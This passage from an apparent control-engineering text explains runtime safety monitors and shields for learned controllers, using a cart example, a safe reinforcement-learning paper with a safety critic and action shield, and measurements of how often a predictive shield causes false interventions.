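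A monitor lets the machine operate normally until something changes. It estimates the parameters and compares them with the map of safe settings. If they are near the boundary, it stops the machine or switches to a fallback such as Schenk and colleagues' slow tuning. This can work only if there is still time to act after the first measurement. In the cart example, the monitor can calculate the gain after one step from how far the cart moved. If the gain is 0.4, the cart is at 0.68, and doubling the command brings it to about 0.01 by step 5, well within the deadline. If the gain is 1.95, the cart has already gone through the wall, to −0.56, when the monitor gets its first measurement.

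Some monitors predict danger without estimating parameters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a network to do this and combines it with a shield that changes unsafe commands. Masses, inertias, joint properties and delays vary during training, and the tests add increasing noise to the commands to find the level at which the monitor stops working.

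A monitor can also cause failures by intervening when nothing is wrong. Lu and colleagues tested a shield that predicts the system's motion and takes over from the network if the prediction shows a violation. The shield turned 4.9% of the underwater vehicle's successful starts into failures, and 41.8% of the car's. They attribute this to prediction errors over long runs (30 steps for the underwater vehicle and 110 for the car). An engineer who adds a monitor therefore has to repeat the sweep with the monitor switched on.
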